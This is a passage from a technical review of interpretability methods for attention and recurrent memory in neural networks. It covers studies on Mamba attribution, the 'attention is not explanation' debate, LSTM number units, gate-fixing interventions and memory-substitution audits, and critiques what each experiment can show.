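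Pitorro and Treviso also used LaTIM to examine a recall failure in Mamba-2. They hid numbers in a text, each with a name, and asked the model for one of them. With one number in 1,024 tokens, the 370-million-parameter model was always right. With two it was right 57.6% of the time, and with four 33.1%. When there were two numbers, it was right 65.4% of the time if the requested number came first and 47.3% if it came second. In one failure, LaTIM's map highlighted both the right and the wrong number, while hidden attention highlighted words such as "mentioned".

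Decay favours the later number, so it can't explain an advantage for the first. The other two factors in the effective weight, write strength and key match, could. The same reasoning applies to a second task, in which a made-up word appeared 68 times and the first few appearances scored much higher than the rest. These patterns suggest a preference for early or novel items, which could explain the high scores instead of relevance.

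### Newer methods and the influence of the gates

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) gives credit for changes to the gates. The method runs a model twice on the same response, once with the original prompt and once with chosen tokens masked, then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Suppose removing the mask raises an output gate from 0.5 to 1 and the read it multiplies from 2 to 4, so that their product rises from 1 to 4. The method credits the read with its change times the average gate value (2 × 0.75 = 1.5) and the gate with its change times the average read value (0.5 × 3 = 1.5).

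For Gated DeltaNet, the method follows changes in the values, keys, queries, retention factors and write strengths, so a full stop that clears the memory can receive a positive or negative score. On the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B, Liang and colleagues improved on an earlier method, FlashTrace, in 9 of 13 tasks on one deletion measure and 12 of 13 on another. The method adds each token's effect through the gates to its effect through the content, so the scores don't separate the two.

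Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, addressed the effect of position in VideoMamba, a video classifier in which one of the two scans runs backwards and ends at the class token. The first frame comes just before the class token in that scan, so decay favours it. They estimated how much signal from each frame could reach the class token, ignoring the frame's content, and divided the frame's score by the square root of that estimate. But the estimate uses the actual gate values, so if the gates kept a frame because of its content, the division also removes part of that effect.

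The method splits the memory state exactly but only approximates what later layers do with it. It also corrects for the final normalisation, which discards the length of the vector that reaches the classifier. A token that only lengthens this vector gets no credit, because that can't change the answer.

### Comparing the maps with human gaze

In *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (October 2026), Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues compared explanation maps with recordings of where people looked. They trained a convolutional network, a vision Transformer and a vision Mamba to classify birds, chest X-rays and facial expressions. None of the models was trained on the gaze data. The researchers made the Mamba's maps with MambaLRP and discarded all negative relevance, because gaze has no equivalent of evidence against an answer.

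The X-ray results are the most striking. Overlap here measures how similar two distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and correlation measures whether the map is stronger where the radiologist looked longer.

| Model and map | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ScoreCAM | 0.74 | 0.35 | 78.50% |
| Transformer, relevance propagation | 0.48 | 0.16 | 81.31% |
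| Transformer with frozen backbone, relevance propagation | 0.65 | −0.04 | 73.83% |
| Vision Mamba, MambaLRP | 0.82 | −0.01 | 63.55% |

On X-rays, the Mamba had the highest overlap with the radiologist's gaze and the lowest accuracy. The reverse was true on birds and faces, where its accuracy was 84% and 97% but its overlap was only 0.34 and 0.36. Freezing most of the Transformer during training also raised overlap and lowered accuracy on X-rays.

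Stefani and colleagues concluded that the Mamba's map highlights the right region of the X-ray but with the wrong intensities. A nearly uniform map could also produce these scores. Suppose a radiologist's gaze divides 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% among four regions, and a map gives each region about 25%, with a little random variation. The overlap is 0.96 and the correlation is likely to be weak, although the map contains no information about where the radiologist looked. The published scores don't include a flat or random map for comparison, so they can't rule this out. The gaze data for the X-rays also came from a single radiologist.

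Stefani and colleagues describe MambaLRP as giving all the relevance at the output gate to the memory's read and none to the gate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues split it equally between the two, and when they left out the gate, their ImageNet score fell from 4.715 to 3.592. If Stefani and colleagues' code follows their description, their study tested maps from a less faithful version of the method.

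A perfect match with gaze would not show that a map is faithful, because a faithful map matches what causes the model's output, and the radiologist's eye movements play no part in that. If the gaze recording were used as the explanation for every model in the study, it would match the radiologist's gaze perfectly, but we would learn nothing about any of the models from it. A faithful map can also match gaze poorly. For example, MambaLRP traced one ImageNet classification partly to a watermark in Chinese. If the classifier did rely on the watermark, a faithful map has to highlight it, and will agree less with the gaze of a person who looked at the object. Stefani and colleagues partly accept this point, saying that resembling human behaviour does not make a model or a method better.

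## Experiments that change the attention weights of a read

Changing the attention weights inside the network and seeing whether the answer changes is a more direct test of an attention map than comparing the map with human gaze.

When a network reads its memory to answer a question, the read weight on a stored item gives that item's share of the read, but not the size or direction of its effect on the answer. Suppose a network computes a score that is linear in what it reads, then answers "playground" if the score is positive and "kitchen" if it is negative. Cell A has a weight of 0.8, and its content alone would give a score of 0.1. Cell B has a weight of 0.2, and its content alone would give −2. The score is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.32, so the network answers "kitchen" because of cell B, even though cell A has 80% of the weight.

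Researchers argued over this problem in 2019, mostly using text classifiers. In these networks, an encoder turns each word into a vector, and an attention layer averages the vectors just as a read weighting averages memory cells, so the results also apply to memory reads.

### Very different weights, same answer

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a network's output. Their main encoder was an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information about every other word. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, filling in missing names in CNN news stories, and answering bAbI questions, which resemble the football example.

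Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a word's input changed slightly. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ for the LSTM ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the tasks. A τ of 0.4 means that the two rankings put about 70% of word pairs in the same order. With a simpler encoder, in which each vector depends only on its own word, the range was 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are also an imperfect measure of importance, but on nearly every task gradients agreed better with the effect of deleting words than the attention weights did.

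Jain and Wallace then shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often tiny, even when one word had held much of the weight.

Finally, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that would change the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights nearly as far from the originals as possible. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. For notes from patients with diabetes, however, changing the weights did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggested that a few decisive words identify these patients.

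Such alternatives are easy to find because different weights can produce the same score. Suppose three stored vectors would give scores of 2, 2 and −1 on their own. The weights (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 0.2) both give 1.4, although they highlight different items. The average film review in the larger of the two review datasets has 179 words, so there are 178 free weights and only one score to preserve.

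### Removing the items with the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an item's weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and recomputed the output. Without rescaling, the read would shrink to a size that never occurred in training. Their main networks classified reviews and questions by attending to sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. Removing the sentence with the most weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents.

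The weights were still informative. Removing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always had a larger effect than removing a random one, and when it did not, the two sentences tended to have similar weights.

An unchanged decision also doesn't prove that the network ignored the sentence. With the scores 2, 2 and −1 and the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the total is 1.4. Removing the first sentence and rescaling the other weights gives 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. The total is still positive because the second sentence holds the same evidence, so the decision doesn't change. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the same problem for whole attention heads, where removing either of two redundant heads has little effect but removing both has a large one.

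Serrano and Smith therefore also kept removing items until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, removing items in order of gradient changed the decision sooner than removing them in order of attention in some texts, and later in others, but the first group was at least 1.6 times as large. The attention weights did much better in models with no encoder, where they ranked items about as well as gradients or better.

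For a memory, this suggests that the weight on a cell is a better guide to an input when the cell holds little besides that input, as in the neural Turing machine's copying task. But the machine wrote its summaries of items at delimiters, so an observer who matched those cells to inputs by the time of writing would wrongly credit the delimiters.

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2020) showed that the weights can also act as a signal themselves. For example, an attention layer could put its weight on a comma in negative film reviews and on a full stop in positive ones. The final layer would then only have to recognise which of the two it received. Removing the comma would change the answer, although the comma is not evidence about the film.

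### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but made two objections to the altered weights. First, Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and bypassed the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Second, finding another explanation doesn't make the first one false. If two sentences both give John's location, for example, a network can get the right answer by reading either.

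Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests of their own on the classification tasks. In the first, they trained LSTMs with equal attention weights on every word. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1 (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other). Shuffling the weights on such tasks reveals little, because the network performs almost as well without learned attention weights.

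They also retrained the ordinary network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For notes from patients without diabetes, the weights differed widely between runs, so the differences Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising.

To answer their own objection about trained models, they trained an adversarial LSTM to match the original network's outputs while moving its attention weights as far as possible from the original's. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores. In these runs, the adversary's weights were between 83% and 93% of the maximum distance from the originals.

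| Task | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | LSTM, adversary | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
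| Film reviews, full length | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The learned weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, so they pick out informative words. The adversary's weights were poor guides on three of the four, and Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that the two sets of weights are not equally good explanations. This second inference is weaker than the first, because an LSTM can carry the evidence from "waste" forward into the vector for "was". A high weight on "was" would then describe the LSTM's read correctly but be a poor guide for a network that sees only the word "was".

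The adversary's scores on anaemia and full-length reviews support Jain and Wallace, because an LSTM learned very different weights and classified as well as the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that weights are often easy to manipulate, though harder than the search over individual texts had suggested. On diabetes, the adversary did worse than an LSTM with equal weights.

Jain and Wallace were right that an attention map over a recurrent encoder is not the only possible account of an output, and that it ranks words quite differently than gradients do. But this doesn't make the learned weights arbitrary, as Wiegreffe and Pinter correctly argued. Neither side showed how to tell whether a particular item determined a particular answer.

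Both studies also relied heavily on classification, where many words can support the same answer, but a memory often has to return one specific item. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that shuffling the weights usually disturbed the output in the CNN question-answering task. In list copying, the output depends even more directly on the weights, because moving the read to a different cell retrieves a different vector. Results from classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how much the read weighting matters in a neural Turing machine that copies a list.

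### Redirecting attention in language models

A Transformer language model has many attention heads in each layer, each with its own weights over the stored tokens. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, studied models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. Averaged over all heads, attention to a token 80 positions back was 82% to 92% lower than to one five positions back. They wanted to know whether this decline limits what the models can use.

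One experiment tested the hypothesis that articles, prepositions and punctuation relay information across a sentence by adding a bonus to the attention score of every such token. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. At a distance of five tokens, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. These are relative increases in small weights, and the share of all attention that moved was much smaller.

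Prediction didn't reliably improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya concluded that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of how much attention they receive.

The experiment is good evidence against the simple remedy of adding attention to function words in every head, which didn't help. It is weaker evidence about attention in general, because every head got the same bonus, whatever its role, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens.

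They also concluded that the decline in attention doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their own figures suggest otherwise. Each model had to rank a target name above three distractors:

| Model | Fall in attention at 80 tokens | Target ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 10% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 90% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 82% | 84% |

Among the three models, those whose attention fell less retrieved better. This is consistent with a causal link, but comparing three models that differ in size and design can't establish one.

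Attention clearly matters in some retrieval tasks. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) examines methods that steer a model's behaviour, in this case its formatting, and that can divert its attention as a side effect. Without steering, LLaMA-3.1-8B almost always found a fact planted in a long text. Ordinary steering sharply reduced its accuracy beyond 4,000 tokens, while a method that limits the diversion of attention kept accuracy higher. Steering may change more than attention, but the result is consistent with the idea that a read has to stay on the one item that holds the answer.

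### Learning which items may affect the prediction

Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, built the difference between reading an item and using it into the network. Their method multiplies each attended item by a learned gate before adding it to the read:

$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, g_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $v_j$ is the item's content, and the gate $g_{ij}$ depends on the query and the item. The network doesn't rescale the products to sum to 1, so closing a gate removes an item's contribution without increasing the others. Training lowers a gate when a larger contribution from that item would increase the error, so the gate reflects whether the item helped with similar questions in training.

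In one test, a language model had to pick out the sentences that support the answer to a question. Without gates, it gave less attention on average to the supporting sentences (0.0129) than to distractors similar to them (0.0136) or random distractors (0.0194). With gates, the average gate value was 0.89 for supporting sentences, 0.51 for similar distractors and 0.47 for random ones. The gates were therefore a better guide than the attention weights to which sentences support the answer.

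The benefit to the network was small. Its ranking score rose from 0.9111 to 0.9141, and the share of wrong sentences among those it selected fell from 22.7% to 22.2%. Across 32 combinations of model and dataset, learning the gates improved the result in 18, worsened it in 12 and made no measurable difference in two. Simpler controls often did as well or better.

The gates seem closer to relevance-driven control than the attention weights do, because they depend on the question as well as the sentence. When Yu and Ha broke the pairing between questions and sentences, the average ranking score fell by 0.0088, but that version's scores varied more than this between runs. Comparing the gates on one sentence under two questions, as in the John and Mary test, would be more informative. Like an attention weight, a gate is a learned number, so an experimenter would still have to change it to measure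 its effect on an answer.

### Repairing an agent's memory

Attention can help diagnose failures even when it doesn't fully explain an answer. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that receive a written record of an earlier task to help with a new one. This memory is ordinary text in the prompt, but the agent reads it through attention.

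Hong and colleagues studied only retrieval heads. According to *DySCO* (2026), these heads attend to earlier occurrences of the token that the model is producing, and they usually make up less than 5% of all heads. Hong and colleagues chose the five heads in each model that gave the most attention to the relevant part of the memory. They recorded how much attention these heads gave to each segment of the record at every step the agent took.

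This measure was checked with interventions. Disabling the highest-scoring heads removed most of the benefit of having a memory, while disabling random heads had little effect. Deleting the 20% of segments that received the most attention hurt performance far more than deleting the 20% that received the least.

The attention patterns helped separate three kinds of failure. In the first, the agent missed the relevant segment. In the second, irrelevant segments competed with it. In the third, called "attended but wrong", the agent attended to the right segment but still acted wrongly. For example, one agent needed to heat a mug and attended to the segment about heating, but it tried to open the microwave because the segment also contained misleading wording about opening it. The attention map correctly identified the segment the agent had read, but the cause of the error was visible only in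 the segment's text.

A second language model used the attention record to rewrite the memory, and the system kept each change only if it passed a test when the agent repeated the task. On simulated household tasks, a Qwen agent's success score rose from 70.9 with the original memory to 81.3, and a LLaMA agent's rose from 26.1 to 47.8. Without the attention-guided stage, the scores were 77.6 and 37.3. Removing that stage removes the second model's rewriting as well as the attention record, so the comparison overstates the evidence for attention itself. Giving the second model a shuffled attention record would separate the record's effect from that of the rewriting.

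### What an attention map needs beside it

An attention map takes little compute to produce and narrows down which items to test, but using it reliably requires knowing which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that averaging attention over all heads explained outputs reasonably well for some models and poorly for others. They blocked random sets of tokens in 2,000 examples, measured the effect on the output, and used the results to learn a coefficient for each head. Maps weighted by these coefficients predicted the effects of removing text from new examples about as well as methods that run dozens of removals on every example.

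These maps add up a separate score for each piece of text, so they can't represent redundancy properly. If either of two sentences is enough for the answer, removing one has no effect but removing both makes the model fail, and no pair of fixed scores can add up to both results. An experimenter who suspects duplicate evidence has to remove the items together.

Blocking attention to an item may also leave copies of its information elsewhere. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that sets a model's attention to one reasoning step to zero and rescales the rest. The method does not correct for the information from the blocked step that later steps already contain, so a small effect may mean that the model got the same information from a later step.

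An attention map also needs a control with the mechanism of interest switched off. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) added a component to steer a language model's attention towards relevant concepts. The model gave relevant concepts 2.76 times as much attention as distractors, but disabling the component changed neither this ratio nor any of the model's answers.

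When one cell receives 80% of the read weighting, an experimenter could remove its weight, both alone and together with the weights of any cells that hold similar content. The experimenter could then compare the effect with that of removing other cells' weights. If removing the first cell's weight changes the answer, the read of that cell mattered. To find out which information in the cell mattered, the experimenter has to keep the weights unchanged and replace the stored contents.

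## Experiments that change the gates or the stored contents

Removing an item's weight from a read shows whether the read mattered, but not how the item stayed in memory until then or what role the gates played. To find out, researchers disable the units that store an item, fix gates at a chosen value, or swap one stored item for another.

### Two units that carry a subject's number

In "The boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb has to agree with "boy", although "cars" is closer. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, investigated how an LSTM trained only to predict the next word in Wikipedia text manages this. They counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

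The network has 1,300 units in two layers. Lakretz and colleagues repeated the test once for each unit, with that unit's output fixed at zero. Disabling a unit consistently reduced accuracy on the hard sentences to about chance for only two units. Disabling one lowered accuracy on sentences with plural subjects, and disabling the other lowered it on sentences with singular subjects.

| Sentence begins | Intact network | Plural unit disabled | Singular unit disabled |
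|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | Fell by less than 10 points | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | Fell by less than 10 points |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | Fell by less than 10 points |
| The boys (verb follows at once) | 100% | Fell by less than 10 points | Fell by less than 10 points |

In each of these two units, the input gate opens when a subject of the matching number arrives, and the number enters the cell. Over the next few words, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate drops towards 0, so "cars" can't replace the stored number. The output gate opens just before the verb.

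The gate readings and the disabling experiment are much more convincing together than either would be alone. A unit with these gate values could store the subject's number without the network ever using it. On the Scratch Pad task, for example, the dynamic bookmark of the Differentiable Working Memory moved in a regular way, but the network never jumped to it. Disabling a unit shows that the network needs it, but not what for. Here the gate values suggest that the unit protects the subject's number from later nouns. If so, disabling it should reduce accuracy most when a noun of the other number comes between the subject and the verb. Accuracy did fall furthest in those sentences, and it hardly fell when the verb immediately followed the subject.

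Lakretz and colleagues trained a decoder on every unit in the network except these two. The decoder recovered the subject's number at first, but after the second noun it gave that noun's number instead. They identified ten units that store the number of the latest noun, and disabling all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences more than disabling random sets of ten. The network therefore had a memory for the latest noun's number alongside one that kept the subject's number when another noun followed.

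Recency can't explain what the two long-range number units keep, and neither can a rule about nouns in general, because "boy" and "cars" are both nouns. The units might instead keep the number of the first noun, since that noun is the subject in every sentence in the table. The best evidence against a first-noun rule is unit 1150, whose activity stays high from the subject to the main verb even when a second noun and verb come between them. Its connections push the forget gates of the two number units strongly towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. Lakretz and colleagues inferred this influence from the connection weights and the unit's activity. They also disabled the unit, alone and together with other units that track sentence structure, but reported only the effect on accuracy. Forcing unit 1150 low halfway through a sentence, then checking whether the two number units store the number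 of "cars", would test the influence directly.

Even if the network passed that test, it might be following a fixed rule to keep the number of whatever noun is the subject. That rule would be enough because an English verb always needs its subject's number, and what is relevant never changes while the sentence stays the same.

Disabling parts of a memory can also show what they do in newer recurrent models, but only if the intact model still retains the input being tested. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) reports that disabling long-term memory channels in a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba model impaired recall of the first item in a sequence. The drop was smaller in longer sequences, probably because the intact model had already lost much of the early input.

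### Holding the forget gates open

To test what a forget gate does, an experimenter can hold its retention factor at 1, so that nothing decays, and rerun the trained network. Lindqvist and Orvieto did this in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (November 2026). They trained single-layer memories, each with eight heads holding 131,072 numbers in total, to copy 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

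Lindqvist and Orvieto switched off writing, erasure and decay while a model reproduced the list, so its gates could act only while it was receiving the list. They also gave it the correct previous token at every step, so that one mistake could not affect the rest of the copy. Then they fixed all retention factors at 1, without retraining, and measured accuracy again.

| Model | Retention factors | Channels with a half-life under one token | Accuracy with learned gates | Accuracy with retention fixed at 1 |
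|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | One per head | 0% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | One per head | 0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Gated linear attention | One per channel | 30.7% | 66.8% | 58.4% |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One per channel | 43.7% | 48.5% | 0.4% |

The two models with one gate per head were unaffected because their gates were already almost completely open. In the gated linear attention model, half-lives were about 200,000 tokens in every head but one, so an item in those heads keeps 98.6% of its strength over 4,096 tokens. In Gated DeltaNet, half-lives exceeded a billion tokens. These models had learned not to forget, which suits a task that needs every token. The list contained no useless tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the same gates would discard them.

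The other two models, which have one gate per channel, probably did worse because they had adapted to their own fast decay. In their fast channels, the median retention factor was about 0.000007 for gated linear attention and 0.00000001 for Kimi Delta Attention, so these channels held almost nothing except the latest token. With retention fixed at 1, they accumulate traces of thousands of tokens, which the rest of the model never learned to handle. The drop doesn't show that forgetting helps these models copy, since plain linear attention and DeltaNet, which have no decay, reached 91.4% and 90.4% with the same amount of memory.

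Kimi Delta Attention may have collapsed because it uses the delta rule. Each write corrects what the memory currently returns, so the extra content disturbs later writes as well as the final reads. In gated linear attention, the extra content disturbs only the reads.

The fast channels may also explain why these two models copied poorly. In a separate recall task, Lindqvist and Orvieto found that the number of items a memory can return grows roughly in proportion to its size. If the fast channels are wasted, gated linear attention has 69% of its memory left, and it copied 73% as accurately as plain linear attention. Kimi Delta Attention has 56% left, and it copied 54% as accurately as DeltaNet.

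Neither outcome is evidence that the gates select tokens by relevance, because every token in the list matters equally and a channel that forgets within one token forgets all of them alike. Accuracy by position fits this explanation. Gated linear attention with one gate per channel copied the first eighth of the list with 65.9% accuracy and the last eighth with 67.7%. Gated DeltaNet was more accurate on recent tokens, with 85.3% for the first eighth and 90.6% for the last, but so was DeltaNet, which has no forget gates. The difference therefore seems to come from overwriting rather than decay.

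Each model in the table comes from a single training run. The fall from 48.5% to 0.4% is far too large to be measurement noise, but another run might produce a different share of fast channels. A useful follow-up would delete the fast channels instead of opening them. If they hold nothing the model needs for copying, accuracy should barely change.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also showed that a model can have much more usable memory than its behaviour suggests. They gave a DeltaNet language model a 4,096-token passage twice. The second time, it predicted about half the tokens correctly, hardly better than if it had never seen the passage. Fine-tuning on copying raised its accuracy to 99.8% with the same memory size.

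They suggested that ordinary text gives a model little reason to learn recall. In their sample of web text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. In the last fifth of training, they repeated sentences within the text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four recurrent architectures, but the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. So when a language model fails to recall something, the cause may be its training rather than the size of its memory.

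### Amplifying the activity of a Mamba layer

Fixing gates at 1 removes a model's control over forgetting. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead kept the learned controls and multiplied some of a Mamba model's internal activations by constants. They looked for a layer that seemed to restrict the flow of information and chose layer 20 of a 130-million-parameter model.

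Within that layer, they worked with 768 components, which they called activation subspaces. They kept the 668 that varied most across inputs, taking this variation as a sign of sensitivity to the signal that sets how strongly a new token updates the memory. They then deleted each of the 668 in turn and measured next-token accuracy. They multiplied a subspace by 5 if deleting it lowered accuracy by at least 2% (435 subspaces), and by 2 if deleting it made little difference (155 subspaces).

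The steered model found a planted fact in 92% of tests, up from 84%, and its accuracy on a set of questions rose from 66.7% to 76.0%. Mohan and colleagues concluded that Mamba routes information through a small number of dominant subspaces. But they amplified 590 of the 768 (77%), so the gains aren't evidence that a small group controls the memory.

Their reported results are also inconsistent in places. They give Mamba's average improvement over six benchmarks as 23.32% and its largest as 17.5%. They report that largest gain on an instruction-following benchmark, but their comparison of steering targets on the same benchmark doesn't show that steering the chosen target helped. It scored 72.5%, the same as the unsteered model. Steering other layers lowered the score to between 59% and 69%, and steering random subspaces in layer 20 lowered it to 67%.

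This kind of steering reveals little about selection because it applies the same multiplier to every token. It can amplify a component but can't strengthen John's location relative to Mary's.

### Replacing what a memory holds

If a model's answer really depends on a stored item, changing the item should change the answer. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this by replacing every occurrence of the correct answer in their documents with a random substitute of similar length, such as "Syrup Check" for "David Bowie", and counting how often a model gave the substitute. They also compared the usual prompt, a statement of the question with the answer missing, with a prompt containing only the four words that came before the answer in the document.

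The table gives results for 1,190 examples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents.

| Test | Full attention, usual prompt | Kimi Delta Attention, usual prompt | Full attention, four-word cue | Kimi Delta Attention, four-word cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, original document | 44.0% | 42.7% | 83.6% | 69.8% |
| Substitute, edited document | 16.4% | 14.4% | 73.8% | 60.3% |
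| Old answer, edited document | 13.4% | 14.6% | 3.8% | 4.8% |

With the usual prompt, Kimi Delta Attention gave the old answer to 14.6% of questions even though the edited document no longer contained it. It answered 15.1% correctly with no document, so the old answers probably came from what it learned in training. The four-word cue retrieved the substitute in 60.3% of cases, so the memory often held the substitute when the usual prompt did not retrieve it. The substitutes may explain part of the gap, because "Syrup Check", for example, is an unlikely name for a singer.

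A memory can also improve a model's output without supplying the right content. Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, tested this in video models by giving them wrong but valid memories. At the moment a model read its memory, they replaced the retrieved content with content from another place, scene or object. The query, the chosen memory locations and all earlier steps stayed the same. They then calculated how much of the memory's benefit survived:

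$$\rho(v)=\frac{S(v)-S_0}{S(v_{\text{correct}})-S_0}$$

Here $S(v)$ is the model's score with memory content $v$, and $S_0$ is its score with no memory content. If a model scores 50 without memory, 90 with the correct memory and 86 with a wrong one, then $\rho$ is 0.9, and only a tenth of the benefit depends on the memory being correct.

Tiwari and colleagues audited three kinds of system. DINO-WM predicts how a scene will look, and they gave it a memory to help when the camera returns to a place. WorldMem generates video of Minecraft. SAM 2 outlines a chosen object and follows it through a video.

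| System | Substituted memory | Share of the benefit that survived |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Another scene | 93% |
| DINO-WM | Average of the memories from training | 102% |
| WorldMem | Another place on the same route | 94.1% |
| WorldMem | A different route and landscape | 43.7% |
| SAM 2 | Another object | About 1% |

The DINO-WM figures come from the dataset with the clearest results. On another dataset, the average memory preserved 70% of the benefit, with wide uncertainty. The SAM 2 figure follows from scores of 0.926 with the correct memory, 0.182 with the wrong one and 0.173 with an empty one. In a harder test, where the object left the scene and came back, the score on its return was 0.459 with the correct memory and 0.000 with the wrong one.

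The average memory contains no information about the current scene, yet it helped DINO-WM as much as the correct memory did. Tiwari and colleagues suggested that almost any typical memory moves the model's internal representation back into a range the model handles well. In support of this, the benefit fell from 102% to 1% as they moved the substitute memory away from the memories seen in training.

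Turning the memory off would have shown that it helps all three systems a lot, but would not have shown these differences. However, the audit tests only whether a model uses what it reads. WorldMem, for example, chooses past frames by camera position, field of view and recency, so its results don't show what a learned gate would keep.

Recurrent memories are harder to edit because one matrix holds many items. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) therefore replaced the whole memory with one that the same model had produced on a closely matched prompt. One prompt, for example, states that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then asks where the ball is. They tested seven hybrid models and replaced the memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer.

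In four of the seven, the odds of answering with the fact in the new memory rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. An answer with an initial probability of 20% would rise to between about 25% and 40%. Late recurrent layers in these models can therefore retrieve facts from their own memory, although the effect is modest.

Kale and colleagues chose exchange over removal because removing a component puts a model into a state it never reaches by itself, so any damage might come from the unfamiliar state instead of the missing information. The same objection applies to the experiment that fixed retention factors at 1, which left Kimi Delta Attention with a memory unlike any that occurred in training.

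### Estimating a memory's usefulness by random retrieval

Judging whether a system keeps the right items requires knowing how useful each one is. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, measured usefulness for language models that store past conversations as text and retrieve a few records for each question. These stores lie outside the network, but the same problem arises in any memory that keeps only some items.

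Deleting a record and checking whether the answers get worse can show whether the record is useful, but only if the retriever sometimes selects it. If the retriever never does, the model receives the same text whether or not the record exists, so the record appears useless even if it contains the answer. In one benchmark, the retriever never selected 61 of the 113 records that the questions required.

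Behnam and Wang therefore randomised retrieval. They reserved a fixed number of the six places in the model's context for records drawn at random from a pool. They estimated a record's usefulness as the average score when it was drawn minus the average score when it was not. With two reserved places, 90 trials and 32 records, each record appears in five or six trials.

The experimenters checked the estimates by measuring how often a required record ranked above one that was not required, where chance is 0.5. Random deletion from the store scored 0.542 and random retrieval scored 0.664. Almost all the improvement came from records that the retriever never selected. However, the experimenters knew which records were required and always included them in the pool. Practical rules for choosing a pool without that knowledge missed nearly all the required records.

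On a second benchmark, estimating usefulness separately for each question raised the score from 0.581 to 0.784. Most required records in this benchmark mattered to only one question in 30. If a record adds 0.3 to the score on that question and nothing on the others, its average usefulness is 0.01. Usefulness on past questions also predicted usefulness on new ones very poorly.

A fair test of relevance-driven control therefore has to announce the task before the items arrive, as in the John and Mary example.

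### A proposed test of relevance-driven control

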